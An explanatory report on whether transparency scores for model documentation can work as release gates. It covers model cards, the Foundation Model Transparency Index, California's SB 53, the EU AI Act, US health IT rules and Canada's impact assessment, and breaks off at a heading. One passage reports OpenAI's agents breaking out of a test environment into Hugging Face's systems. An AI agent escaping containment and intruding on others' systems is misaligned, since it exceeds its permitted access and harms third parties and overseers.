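# Transparency scores as release gates for machine-learning systems: what a threshold can and cannot establish

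## What a transparency release gate is

A release gate is a condition a machine-learning system must meet before its developer makes it available to users, customers or the public. With a transparency release gate, someone scores how much the system's documentation discloses, and the developer releases the system only if the score reaches a set threshold.

A hypothetical company has trained a model that summarises hospital discharge letters for family doctors. The team that built it has written a model card, a published document on the model's uses, tests, risks and limits. A reviewer checks the card against a list of fifty items, such as whether it gives the source of the training data and the error rate on letters about children. Each item the team has addressed earns two points. The team has addressed 39, so the card scores 78. The company requires at least 75, so it releases the model.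 With 37 items, the card would have scored 74, and the team would have had to go back and write more.

The checklist and its points make up a transparency metric, a rule that turns what a developer has disclosed into a number or grade. Each item on the checklist is an indicator. The threshold is the lowest score that passes, here 75, and the gate is the company's rule against releasing a model that scores below it.

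Real metrics look much like this one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives each developer a 0 or a 1 on 100 indicators. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses an automated pipeline to collect public documentation and score its completeness, the share of required items that a document addresses, for under $3 for 50 models. Neither score determines whether a model is released. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer to a gate because its intended users include engineers who are preparing a release and want to know which required fields are still missing. Those engineers can treat a low score as advice, whereas a gate would stop the release.

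### Gates on the system and gates on its documents

Many gates in software engineering test the product itself. These are performance gates, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, contains a formal definition of one. The gate is a function. It takes in the verdicts of a set of test scenarios, together with a measure of how much the tests covered, and it returns one of three decisions:

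- deploy, if the test suite passes and coverage reaches a set minimum;
- block, if the suite fails;
- send to a person for review, if the verdict is inconclusive or coverage is too low.

A transparency gate can take the same form. Let D be the documents, S the metric and T the threshold. The developer releases the system if S(D) ≥ T and holds it back if S(D) < T. The formula does not include the system itself. In the hospital example, a card that reports errors in 20% of summaries gets the same two points as a card that reports errors in 2%, because the points are only for disclosing the rate. The developer would also hold back an excellent model if its card were only one paragraph long.

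Some engineering teams check a model's performance and its records in the same pipeline. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build ethical, legal and safety requirements into working machine-learning systems. It describes pipelines that automatically block an update if the model misses its safety thresholds or lacks a traceable record of the data and code behind it (verifiable provenance).

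The provenance check, like a transparency gate, relies on records, but software can compare those records with the thing they describe. In some designs, a program computes a digital fingerprint of the datasets, code and trained model, and any later change to one of them produces a mismatch. Software cannot check a model card's statement about intended use this way. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed architectures and prototypes for provenance work, but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

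### Disclosure and explainability

"Transparency" has several meanings in this literature, and a gate of this kind concerns only one. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) distinguishes transparency as explainability from transparency as disclosure, which is how much detail a system's producer gives to buyers, users and the public. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. In that chapter, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user.

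Suppose the hospital model leaves a penicillin allergy out of one patient's summary. A doctor might ask for an explanation of what in the letter or the model led to the omission. The doctor might also ask how often the model omits allergies and whether the developer has published that figure, which are questions about disclosure. The developer could answer either kind of question without being able to answer the other.

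Documentation also differs from disclosure. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that a company may document a system completely without sharing the documents externally, and that what it does publish may omit details in its internal files. Whoever sets up a gate therefore has to decide whether the reviewer scores the internal or the published documents.

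### Where model cards came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They complained that people learned about systematic errors in commercial models only after companies had put those models to use. For example, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no document to check for such weaknesses.

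The remedy was a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Its nine suggested sections run from basic details and intended use, through test data and results, to ethical considerations and caveats. The core is the results, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down by group, and by combinations of traits such as age and gender, because an overall average can hide a failure. In their sample card for a smile detector, the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

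"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a card that accompanies a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. The card therefore follows the release decision and was not designed as a test for it. The paper also describes the card's nine sections as adaptable and not exhaustive, which suits a template better than a scoring sheet. According to the paper, a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the people who write it, and the paper recommends using other tools alongside it, including third-party audits.

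A year later, Raji and Yang (2019) made the general case for documentation in *ABOUT ML*, a project of the Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies, civil society groups and universities. The project started from the observation that 47 of 50 statements of AI principles in one collection mentioned transparency, yet engineers had little guidance on how to put it into practice. Raji and Yang argued that documentation was cheap, fitted into existing workflows and was simpler than most technical work on fairness. They called it "a promising practical intervention" that could help users, external auditors and procurement departments.

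Partnership on AI acknowledged that nobody agreed on which basic facts a developer should disclose, and it promised recommendations rather than a rigid list of requirements. It did not settle the vocabulary either. Its project overview, *Section 1*, uses "transparency" to cover explainability and interpretability as well as disclosure, which is a wider sense than the one that matters for a release gate.

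### Who reads the documents

Readers of a model card use it to make different decisions. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, buyers can use documentation to set clear expectations in their requests for proposals, and people who buy for organisations stress the value of seeing test results at that stage. Users want a clear account of risks to help them decide whether to use the system. Compliance teams and external auditors look for information on impact and liability. According to Mitchell and colleagues, regulators and other policymakers want to know how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people. In some places, they also enforce legal duties to disclose.

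Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) observe in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that some of these readers care about the model, some about the whole system built around it and some about the company. They conclude that a single report cannot satisfy everyone. A benchmark result may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope's, so both have an interest in the reporting standards they favour, but their point about audiences does not depend on those standards.

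In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups rated all 13 transparency features as important and put accuracy and privacy at the top of their priorities for an AI tool. They differed much more in their experience of current transparency practice. Only 28% of end-users felt that it reflects their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Only 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, which document a deployed system as a whole, against 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The policymaker figures are less reliable, since each respondent counts for almost two percentage points and the researchers recruited many of them through personal networks, but the gap between end-users and builders is too wide for this kind of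 imprecision to matter.

The groups also differed on some priorities. Policymakers rated independent audits and information about training data higher than the other groups did. End-users gave higher ratings to citations and sources, which appear in a system's answers and not in the model card a reviewer sees. But when Smith and colleagues moved end-users from a low-stakes question to one about health, the share who wanted to know the system's usage limits, a standard part of a model card, rose from 12% to 44%.

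A checklist of fifty items is more useful to some readers than to others, whether or not its designers intended that. If thirty of the items covered training data and two covered usage limits, the checklist would help a policymaker more than it would help a patient.

### What a gate might be for

A company could adopt the 75-point rule for at least four reasons, and the same score of 78 would mean something different under each.

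It might want to make information public, in which case the gate has met its goal once the 39 items are where a doctor can find them. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They list informing people downstream as one of four ways documentation could improve the governance of AI, along with better communication between teams, ethical reflection, and better development and oversight in general.

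A release gate might be meant to make the team reflect before release, in which case the benefit comes while the team is writing the documentation. For example, someone reaches the item about children's letters, finds that nobody has tested the model on any, and runs the test. Raji and Yang thought documenting was valuable in itself for this reason, and even a card that is never shared outside the organization could serve this purpose. The evidence is mixed. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognized the same concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn them into a plan of action. However, the study looked at people who read documentation, and writing it could have a different effect.

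A third aim is to give outsiders something to check. An auditor who has the published error rate and the test data behind it can rerun the test and compare the results. The documents may be the only evidence of how the company worked, such as who reviewed the model and what they decided, because testing the finished system won't reveal this.

Or the company might want to show that the model is safe. This is the hardest claim to support with a score, because it is about the model rather than the card. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

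A company can want all four, but they place competing demands on the documents. An auditor needs detail that most patients couldn't follow. Winecoff and Bogen cite the technical reports for the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4, which can run past 50 dense pages and serve AI researchers better than anyone else. They also note that there is little direct evidence that documentation improves governance through any of their four routes.

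### The argument for gates

Whichever purpose a developer or regulator has in mind, the case for a transparency gate rests on four premises.

1. **The score tracks how much the developer has disclosed.** A card that scores 78 tells its readers more about the model than a card that scores 60.
2. **Enough disclosure is a good sign of what the gate is for.** If the purpose is public information, the two nearly coincide. If the purpose is safety, the premise is that well-documented systems tend to be safe ones.
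3. **Some number separates enough disclosure from too little.** In the example that number is 75, and the company has a reason to treat a 74 differently from a 76.
4. **The number keeps its meaning once release depends on it.** A 78 from a team that needed 75 to ship is as informative as a 78 from a team with nothing riding on the result.

If all four claims hold, a system that reaches the threshold has enough of whatever the gate is meant to secure, and the developer may release it. A ranking of developers published for general interest needs only the claim that scores track disclosure. The other three are needed when someone who can stop a release acts on the score.

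## Where documentation already decides whether a system may be released

Several governments already make a document a condition of putting an AI system into use, or come close to it. Their rules differ in what the developer has to do:

- produce the document at all (an existence rule);
- produce one that covers set topics (a contents rule);
- produce one that reaches a set score (a score rule).

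The 75-point gate on the hospital model is a score rule. California, the European Union and the US health department have all written contents rules, but none of them converts the contents into a score. Canada requires federal departments to score their automated decision systems before using them, but that score measures risk, and a high score adds duties rather than blocking use. No frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general models) appears to have tied its releases to a transparency score. The four premises have therefore not been fully tested in practice, although most parts of such a gate are in use somewhere.

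### California's transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

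Every such report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A team could write all of that quickly, and none of it covers how often the model is wrong or how it behaved in safety tests.

Large developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. That framework is a separate public document describing how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but the law then requires it to comply with them.

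SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A completeness score does not check whether statements are true, so the hospital company's card would still score 78 if one of its 39 answers were false. But the ban would not cover a false error rate for penicillin allergies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

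Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A scoring gate would need a rule for redacted items, since the developer has addressed them but the public can't read them.

No state official has to read the report before the developer releases the model. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but does not face this fine.

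*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the design as one in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check it. The design is a weak release gate because a developer can release a model without a report and face any consequences only afterwards.

#### How enforcement stands

The clearest dispute over the law's contents rule concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a framework under which it would rate each new model's risk from tier one to tier three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without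 assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Its system cards assess the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the company says the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. The Midas Project objects that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

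All three models had system cards, so they would have passed a rule that only requires a card to exist. They might also have passed a general checklist, because the cards do report risk evaluations. A reader can find the alleged gap only by comparing each card with what the developer promised in a different document. A nonprofit made that comparison after the models were already in use.

California has since sued OpenAI, but over something else. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena over the incident in September and said the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The state filed its suit on 16 November. The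 department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which long predate SB 53.

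Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The act's wording suggests one reason. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to third parties for use, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing. A release gate does nothing about harm that a model causes before release, however good its documents are.

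New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, compares their laws with California's SB 53.

### The European Union's documentation form

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models more widely, and it asks for more detail. A provider must:

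- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare the information for other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

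The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts much of this into a model documentation form. A company that signs the Code promises to have the information ready when it places a model on the market, to keep it current and to retain old versions for ten years. The form covers, among other things, the model's version and release date, its architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, how the provider gathered and filtered the training data, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, in which they justify releasing the model as well as describe it.

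Each entry in the form is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies further down the supply chain. None is marked for the public, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing. Much of Article 53 therefore governs what internal files must contain. In the hospital example, it would apply to the folder on the company's server but not to the card on the website.

The AI Office does not approve the file before release, but a bad file can have much more serious consequences than in California. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall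 a model. This power is the closest to a release gate, but the Commission uses it on models that are already on sale.

### Prediction tools in American health records

US health software had a requirement closer to a true release gate, because certification comes before sale. In December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule, HTI-1, that added AI documentation to its certification scheme for electronic health records. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments, so a vendor without certification loses much of its market.

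From January 2025, if a vendor's certified software came with a predictive tool, such as one that flags patients at risk of sepsis, the vendor had to let users see 31 "source attributes" of the tool. These included its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, its test results and what the developer had done about fairness. The rule did not require a minimum level of performance, so a vendor could disclose a poor test result and still comply, as with the hospital model's card.

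In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the source attributes as part of broad cuts to its certification requirements. If the proposal took effect, a vendor that had compiled all 31 could stop showing them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada comes closest to a numerical rule. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is a questionnaire, for any system that makes or helps make administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. They complete it when design begins and again before the system goes into production, then publish the final results, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The government therefore requires an assessment for every such system, and the assessment also produces a score.

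The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the likely impact and the data. The questions on impact and data account for 107 of those points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks data quality, whether people can challenge a decision and how it protects privacy.

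The risk points make up the raw impact score. As a percentage of the maximum, that score, after any deduction for mitigation, places the system in one of four levels. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making attaches duties to each level, of which these are the main ones:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
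| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | The system may | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

Even a system that scores 100% can be released, but the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, has to approve it.

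A department deducts 15% from the raw score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and deducts nothing if it earns less. With 77 points available, 80% is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62.

Take a system with a raw score of 28%, which puts it in Level II. With 61 mitigation points it stays there. With 62, its score becomes 28 × 0.85 = 23.8%, and it drops to Level I. The department no longer needs an expert review, and the risks that produced the 28% are the same as before. (If the Secretariat meant 15 percentage points, the score would be 13%, which is also Level I.)

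The 15% deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is not far above a boundary. Raw scores from 26% to about 29% fall from Level II to Level I, those from 51% to about 59% fall from III to II, and those from 76% to about 88% fall from IV to III. The upper limits come from dividing each boundary by 0.85. The drop from III to II matters most because a person no longer has to make the final decision. This happens to a system with a raw score of 55%, which the deduction reduces to 46.75%.

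Some of the mitigation points are for documentation and disclosure, such as having a written process for testing data for bias and making it public. These points act as a small transparency score within the risk score, so a department could lower a system's level by publishing more, even though transparency and risk are different things.

Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A department that does not know whether its system creates barriers for disabled people would get the same points as one that had checked and found none.

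#### One published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning system for employment insurance. Staff have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim, and about 300,000 of these recalculations build up each year. The model predicts whether each one will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and send the rest to officers. Staff check a random sample of the closed cases by hand.

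The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. The department made no deduction and rated the system Level I. It needed no expert review, notice to claimants or special approval, and it may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department used an earlier, shorter version of the questionnaire. The same scores would be 18% of today's maximum for risk and 38% of today's maximum for mitigation.

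The written answers are less reassuring than the score. The same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for important cases, appears as the answer to six questions. Two of the questions are about why the system will have little or no effect on people's rights and freedoms, and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, none of which the paragraph mentions.

Two other answers conflict. In the risk section, the department says that the system connects to other IT systems, which adds four points. In the mitigation section, it says that the information stays in a closed system with no connections to other systems, which earns one point. Changing either answer would probably leave the system in Level I, but the contradiction raises doubts about how carefully anyone read the form before publishing it.

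In its most informative answer, the department reports that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%, and that in the worst case the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is due a higher benefit. It still rates the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". That might be fair if the sums are small, but the form does not give them. A reviewer who scored only completeness would give full marks to all of these answers, including the paragraph pasted in six times.

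### Scoring models against the European form

Choosing which model to use is a kind of release decision for a public buyer. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 language models for use in German public administration. They work at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports. They tested the models on tasks such as summarising official documents and scored how much each provider discloses. A buyer could use that disclosure score as a gate.

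This transparency matrix has 21 questions. Twenty follow the Code of Practice's documentation form, and the last is whether the provider has signed the Code. Each question is worth 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear, verifiable information, for a maximum of 42. The team used only public sources: the provider's website, model cards and the developer's research papers.

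Scores ran from 18 to 38, with a mean of 26.9, or 64% of the available points. Providers earned 97% of the points for architecture and basic properties, but only 48% for training data and 11.5% for computing and energy. Only one of the 39 models had a description of the types of AI system it suits. Providers that had signed the Code scored barely higher than the others (27.6 against 26.3) and disclosed less about training data and energy.

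A low score does not show that a provider has broken EU law. The form is mainly intended for regulators, who may receive information the public never sees, and providers of older models still have time to comply.

Dalerci and colleagues publish the scores to help buyers compare models and do not set a pass mark. If a ministry adopted the hospital company's 75% as a pass mark, a model would need 32 of the 42 points. Only two of the 39 models would pass, Apertus 70B with 38 points and Apertus 8B with 32, both from the Swiss AI initiative. Eight more would miss by one point. The ministry would also have to reject Mistral Large 3, which ranked first of the 39 at summarising German documents.

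Two of the eight near misses are Llama models from Meta, which has declined to sign the Code. Signing is worth two points, so Meta could raise both models to 33, enough to pass, without disclosing anything more about either. The scoring is also hardly precise enough for one point to decide the result. The team used an AI agent to check its human scorers, and the two disagreed on 27.4% of the answers. A team member reviewed each disagreement, but all eight models are one point short, so a different judgement on one question could change which of them the ministry may buy.

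### Documentation checks in development pipelines

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes adding documentation completeness to the automated checks that can already block a release.

The design has three gates at each of four stages (data collection, training, deployment and monitoring). A metric gate tests performance and safety, and an "eco" gate checks carbon and water use. A governance gate checks procedure, including complete documentation, lawful data processing, human oversight and transparency controls. When a developer submits a change, the software returns a decision to pass, block or throttle it, along with the reasons and a signed record for auditors. A single failed governance check blocks the change, regardless of the other results.

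Catapang does not define how complete a document has to be. Each team registers its own thresholds in advance, and the record format accepts either a number or a true/false value. A team could check whether the ten required headings are present, which would be a contents rule, or set a minimum of 0.75 for the share of items addressed, which would be the same as the hospital company's gate.

The proposal comes with a plan for testing whether the gates work, which none of the legal rules above has. Two reviewers who do not know the gate's decisions would label 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents as safe or risky. Researchers would then work out two error rates for each check:

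- the probability that the gate blocks a change, given that it is safe;
- the probability that the gate passes a change, given that it is risky.

For the documentation check, these figures would help test whether disclosure is a good sign of safety. If the check passed risky changes as often as safe ones, complete documentation would be no guide to risk. Catapang reports no results, so for now the framework shows that such a gate is easy to specify, but not whether it would help.

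### Models released before their documentation

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, under the label "experimental". It published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later.

An existence gate would have delayed the model by those three weeks or, more likely, made Google write the card sooner. Users would have had at least a basic account of the model from the first day. But the gate would have allowed release on 16 April whatever the card contained. The first version was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. It would have failed a rule requiring results from those tests. Google published a fuller account later.

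OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. An existence gate would have stopped that release too, but only if it applied to models that the developer regards as less advanced.

SB 53 came into force about nine months after these releases, and it would not automatically settle either case. A 22-day gap would now break the law if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the release counted as deployment. A company might argue that an "experimental" release falls under the act's exclusion for models shared primarily for development or evaluation, though this would be hard to argue for a model that ordinary customers were using. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 required a report would depend on its training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The act does not require transparency reports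 to state training compute, so when a developer publishes no report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it owed one.

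## How documentation is turned into a score

Before the reviewer opened the hospital company's model card, somebody had picked the fifty items, decided what counts as addressing one, chosen which documents the reviewer should read, and given every item two points. The company's score of 78 depends on those decisions. The first premise of the case for gates is that the score tracks how much the team has disclosed. Two published metrics show how differently people can make these decisions and how much the score depends on them.

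*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 companies that build large general-purpose models. The team spent a year on it. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models for all of its scoring.

### Choosing what to count

The index's 100 yes-or-no indicators fall into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, mainly training data and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model and how the company monitors and restricts that use. Wan and colleagues drew up the list from research on AI transparency and their earlier editions of the index, and outside researchers reviewed it.

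The scoring scheme in *AI Transparency Atlas* has eight sections, which combine the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, the Stanford index and headings common in existing model cards. The paper's text repeatedly refers to 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. The weights of those 36 add up to 100%, so the table is at least a complete scheme. If the software scored only 23, a reader can't tell which of the 36 it merged or left out.

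An earlier proposal used no fixed checklist. In *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions* (2019) and a 2021 follow-up paper, Barclay and colleagues suggested listing the data sources and people that contributed to a model, then judging how visible each contribution is to outsiders. The list would be longer for a model built from twenty datasets than for one built from two. The method's weakness is that outsiders may not know when a contribution is missing from the list.

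OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has a tool that generates AI bills of materials for models on Hugging Face. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the parts of an AI system. The tool fills in the fields it can and scores how complete the inventory is, weighting some fields more heavily than others. Software can check whether the licence field has an entry more easily than it can assess whether a description of the training data would be useful to readers.

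When an index uses a fixed list of indicators, a disclosure that matches none of them earns nothing. For example, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about the mental health effects of its models after release, but no indicator in their index covers that topic, so these disclosures add nothing to OpenAI's score.

### From a question to a point

Each indicator consists of a question, the criteria for awarding the point and an example of a good answer. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, from the research centre that publishes the index, shows how this worked for the indicator on training compute:

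1. The question is whether the developer discloses how much computing it used in the model's final training run.
2. The criteria call for a figure in suitable units, such as the number of arithmetic operations, to at least one significant figure. The developer also has to describe how it arrived at the figure, which should cover every stage of training.
3. IBM answered that its Granite 3.0 8B model took about 5.66 × 10^23 operations. It had measured 6.8 × 10^17 operations per hour on each processor (GPU) and multiplied that by 832,102 GPU-hours.
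4. The scorers noted the figure as their reason and awarded the point.

This is about as clear as scoring gets, but it still involved some judgement. IBM did not say whether its figure included the later fine-tuning stages, and the scorers did not address this in their one-line reason. IBM also answered for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model under assessment. Other answers in the same report are about Granite 3.1 and Granite 4. This mixture may be acceptable in an index that compares companies, but a release gate needs documents about the version being released.

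A yes-or-no indicator also gives no credit for partial answers. To earn the first point in the index, a developer must make clear which of seven methods it used to acquire training data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. IBM listed four methods in one sentence and got the point. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives a much longer answer. It reports that DeepSeek trained its base model on web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained text written by OpenAI's models, and that the company licenses data from third parties. DeepSeek got 0 because the scorers could not tell whether it had crawled for the e-books or taken them from an existing dataset, and because it had not fully explained the data for later training.

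Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google 0 for its licensed data sources, after Google replied that it does not publicly disclose them. The index gives a refusal the same score as several paragraphs that fall short of the criteria.

Answers that meet the threshold also get the same score, however detailed they are. For the indicator on data processing, IBM described eight steps, from removing code without a permissive licence to scoring the difficulty of training examples. DeepSeek gave a general paragraph about filtering out personal information, hate speech and spam. Both earned the point, even though the criteria ask for all of the methods a developer used. The scorers accepted that DeepSeek had made its general methods clear, which is a softer standard than they applied to its data sources.

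Suppose one developer gives most of the required information on ten indicators and another gives all of it on three. They would score 0 and 3 on the index, although the first has probably told its readers more.

*AI Transparency Atlas* handles partial answers with three labels. A disclosure is "detailed" if it is specific enough to act on, "mentioned" if it is superficial or vague, and "absent" if the search found nothing relevant. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards, about 65% had something on safety evaluation, but much of it was superficial. The paper does not specify how many points "mentioned" earns. A model with that label on every line would score 50 if "mentioned" earned half the points of "detailed" and 25 if it earned a quarter.

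### Finding the documents

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators and gave them four weeks, with extensions of up to two more. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For six other important companies, the team wrote the reports itself from public information.

Reports written by companies scored 54 on average, and those written by the team scored 25. The companies had an advantage because they could disclose information that no search would have found. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only company-written reports earned the point. Providing this information still counts as disclosure because Stanford publishes the reports.

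But companies that agree to take part may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators for which a searcher could always find the evidence, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Participants averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the other companies averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, 54 to 25. The comparison is rough because it uses only six indicators, but it suggests that much of the difference in total scores comes from taking part.

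Companies could then respond to their initial scores. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points; AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of these gains came from new information and some from explaining information already disclosed. A company with a release gate would have to decide whether to give its teams a similar chance to respond, because a ten-point gain would raise a card from 66 to 76, past the hospital company's threshold.

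#### An AI agent against human searchers

For the six companies that did not submit reports, the team also built a search agent on Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 model. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches of the company's own sites and read any PDFs it found. It returned a score of 0 or 1 with its evidence and reasons. Human searchers worked on the same companies separately, and the team compared the results.

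| Average number of indicators per company | Agent missed information that people found | Agent found information that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

The agent did better than the human searchers for five of the six companies and tied with them on the sixth, Alibaba, where each missed information on 16 indicators. It did best on downstream topics. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about usage and policies are scattered across many pages, whereas facts about training data are usually in a few long documents that someone has to read closely.

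People's mistakes were mostly omissions. The agent also produced false positives, passages that looked relevant but did not answer the question. The DeepSeek report appears to contain one. For the indicator on web crawlers, a developer has to name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out, but one of the findings listed is that DeepSeek's terms of service forbid *users* from using robots and spiders. The entry is in the format the team told the agent to use, and the indicator scored 0.

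Wan and colleagues do not report how many false positives there were, so the table makes the agent look more accurate than it was. They checked everything the agent found, which often took expert knowledge, and did not use its scores in the published index. Newer models may well produce fewer false positives. When a score is used as a release gate, a passage the reviewer misses may lead the company to hold back a well-documented system, while a false positive can let a poorly documented one through.

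The pipeline behind *AI Transparency Atlas* relies on automated search alone. For each subsection, software writes queries, sends them to a search service and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. The right passage is hard to find because developers do not use standard headings. The documents examined in the paper had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. If the search misses a passage, the developer loses the points even though it has published the information.

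### Two people or three language models

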